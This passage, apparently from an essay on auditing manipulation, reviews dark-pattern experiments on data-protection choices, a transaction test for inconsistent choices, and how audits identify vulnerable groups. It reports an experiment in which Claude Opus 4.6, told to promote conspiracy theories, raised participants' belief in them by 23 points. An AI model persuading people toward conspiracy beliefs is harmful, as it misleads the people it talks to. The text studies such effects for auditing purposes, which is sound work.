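In their first study, 7,430 people in six European countries said how much data protection was worth to them, from nothing to "5 euros or more". They then chose between two entertainment packages. One was cheaper but involved selling the customer's data, and the discount was always 2.50 euros less than the person's own valuation. Someone who valued data protection at 4 euros was therefore offered 1.50 euros to give it up and should have refused. Participants knew they would earn ten times as much for a choice that matched their valuation.

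*Testing for Manipulation*, an earlier version of the work, explains why it is a mistake for a person to give up data protection for 1.50 euros if they would pay 4 euros to get it back. Someone who made both trades would end up with the package they started with and 2.50 euros less.

The researchers tried three dark patterns. One hid the data terms behind three dots, another added an emotional sales message, and the third combined that message with a picture matched to the person's gender and personality. Some participants also had to confirm their choice. The researchers randomly put people under time pressure by deducting money for each second they took, or encouraged them to think by paying them to explain their choice.

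| Inconsistent choices | Encouraged to think | Under time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Plain design | 37.8% | 45.5% |
| Dark patterns | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| Dark patterns, then a confirmation step | 46.6% | 48.6% |

Among people encouraged to think, hiding the terms had the largest effect, at 12 points. The confirmation step made no significant difference. These figures may understate the harm done by the dark patterns, because 24% of participants chose "5 euros or more", and the discount was far too small to tempt anyone who valued data protection at, say, 10 euros.

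The second study, with 409 people in Italy, shows most clearly how this test differs from a test of effectiveness. The researchers assigned each participant a value for data protection and paid them the value of their package minus its price. With a plain design, 36% chose inconsistently. Hiding the terms raised this to 79%. A coloured button and a catchy message raised it from 36% to 53% when they promoted the data-selling package, and lowered it to 21% when they promoted the package with data protection. A test of effectiveness would flag both versions, but the transaction test flags only the harmful one. However, the evidence that the helpful version benefited people is weaker than the drop to 21% suggests, because their average earnings rose only slightly and the difference was not significant.

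The transaction test also produces an average, so it can hide a small group as easily as any other average. Bogliacino and colleagues describe a case in which most customers would gain from a new offer but stick with the old one out of habit. Say 70 of 100 customers would gain by switching and 30 would lose:

| | Plain design | New offer as the default |
|---|---|---|
| Switch, and gain | 30 of 70 | 60 of 70 |
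| Switch, and lose | 0 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Inconsistent choices | 40 | 25 |

The design passes because it corrects 30 mistakes and causes 15, but the people who value data protection most make all 15 of the new mistakes. An auditor could find these people by running a causal forest or a rule search with inconsistent choice as the outcome. The auditor could include how much each person values data protection as a trait, since that valuation predates the design.

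The test is harder to apply to chatbots. Bogliacino and colleagues warn that the result is biased if a design changes what people want. They consider this unlikely for most dark patterns, which interfere with how people choose, but a chatbot can argue about what matters. If it gives someone a good reason to care less about data protection, the test would count their new choice as a mistake. An auditor can avoid this by assigning values, as in the second study, or by paying for correct answers, as Liu and colleagues did. Neither works for political opinions, because payment can't define the right answer.

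Some people will also reject the test's result for the helpful version because they think bypassing someone's reasoning is itself a harm. They would still call it manipulation to trick a person into the better choice.

### Why hurried consumers looked less affected

Bogliacino and colleagues use time pressure to stand in for vulnerability. This avoids circular reasoning because they assigned the pressure at random instead of inferring from the results who was vulnerable. The pressure was strong, with hurried people taking 24 seconds to choose on average, compared with 144 seconds for the others.

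Hurried people made more mistakes under every design, but dark patterns raised their mistakes by only 5.4 points, compared with 9.5 for people encouraged to think. A search for the largest treatment effect would therefore identify the people encouraged to think as the susceptible group. The researchers suspect "crowding out". With a yes-or-no outcome, a dark pattern can't worsen the result for someone who would choose wrongly under the plain design, and time pressure may already have caused mistakes among the people the dark pattern would have misled.

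This is plausible but uncertain. If the conditions were about equal in size, the difference between 9.5 and 5.4 has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could be due to chance. If time pressure affected only people whom a dark pattern would have caught anyway, both groups would have made mistakes equally often under dark patterns. The hurried group's error rate was 3.6 points higher, nearly two standard errors, which suggests that crowding out is at most part of the explanation.

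An auditor should report both how often each group chooses badly and how much the manipulation increases that rate. Hurried people need help even if the dark pattern isn't the main reason for their mistakes.

### Changing the outcome or the model

A developer that defines vulnerability by an outcome can lower the measured vulnerability by choosing a different outcome. In the fourth conspiracy experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in conspiracy theories by 23 points when told to promote them. The proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting the theory rose by only 8.8 percentage points, which was not quite statistically significant. A developer that reported only the sharing result could say it had found no clear effect.

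The choice of outcome also changes who looks vulnerable. Among people to whom the AI promoted a theory, changes in belief and sharing had a correlation of 0.41. If both were normally distributed, only about 27% of the people in the top tenth for belief change would also be in the top tenth for sharing change. The DeepMind audit has a similar pattern between countries. In policy and health, Indian participants made more commitments than others but strengthened their beliefs less often, although these are raw rates rather than effects of the AI.

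Auditors can limit this freedom by having someone other than the developer choose the outcomes before the audit and by requiring results for every chosen outcome.

A group that is susceptible to one model may also not be susceptible to another. When GPT-5.2 was told to promote conspiracy theories, it mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. People whom Claude easily misled might be among those GPT-5.2 corrects most. The model can also change during an audit. Google upgraded Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro while Costello and colleagues were collecting data. The developer should therefore test the group again on each new version before removing a safeguard or continuing to rely on it.

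### A defence of starting from outcomes

The best reply to this criticism is that every category of vulnerable people is ultimately based on observed outcomes. Lawmakers presumably protect children because people saw children being exploited. Doctors discover a peanut allergy when somebody reacts to peanuts, and the diagnosis is still informative because it predicts what will happen next time. On this view, searching outcomes is a sound way to produce hypotheses, and the reasoning is circular only if the auditor never tests them.

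The reply is right about where categories come from, and this also applies to the legal categories. Past harm to some older people doesn't establish that a chatbot moves older people further than others, so an auditor should test age in the same way as a trait found with a forest. The legal categories have one advantage because they are based on experience with many sellers and many kinds of harm, while a discovered group may rest on one scale and one model.

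The reply is weaker if "testing" only means repeating the audit with new participants. Repeating it guards against chance findings but not against the other errors. In the scale example, the 4-point gap between younger and older people would appear again in any new sample with the same scale and similar first views. A group that responds well to good evidence would also keep moving further than others, and the auditor would keep calling it vulnerable. To catch these errors, the second study has to change the measurement too, for instance by adding a truthful AI, a task with known right answers or a scale on which everyone has room to move.
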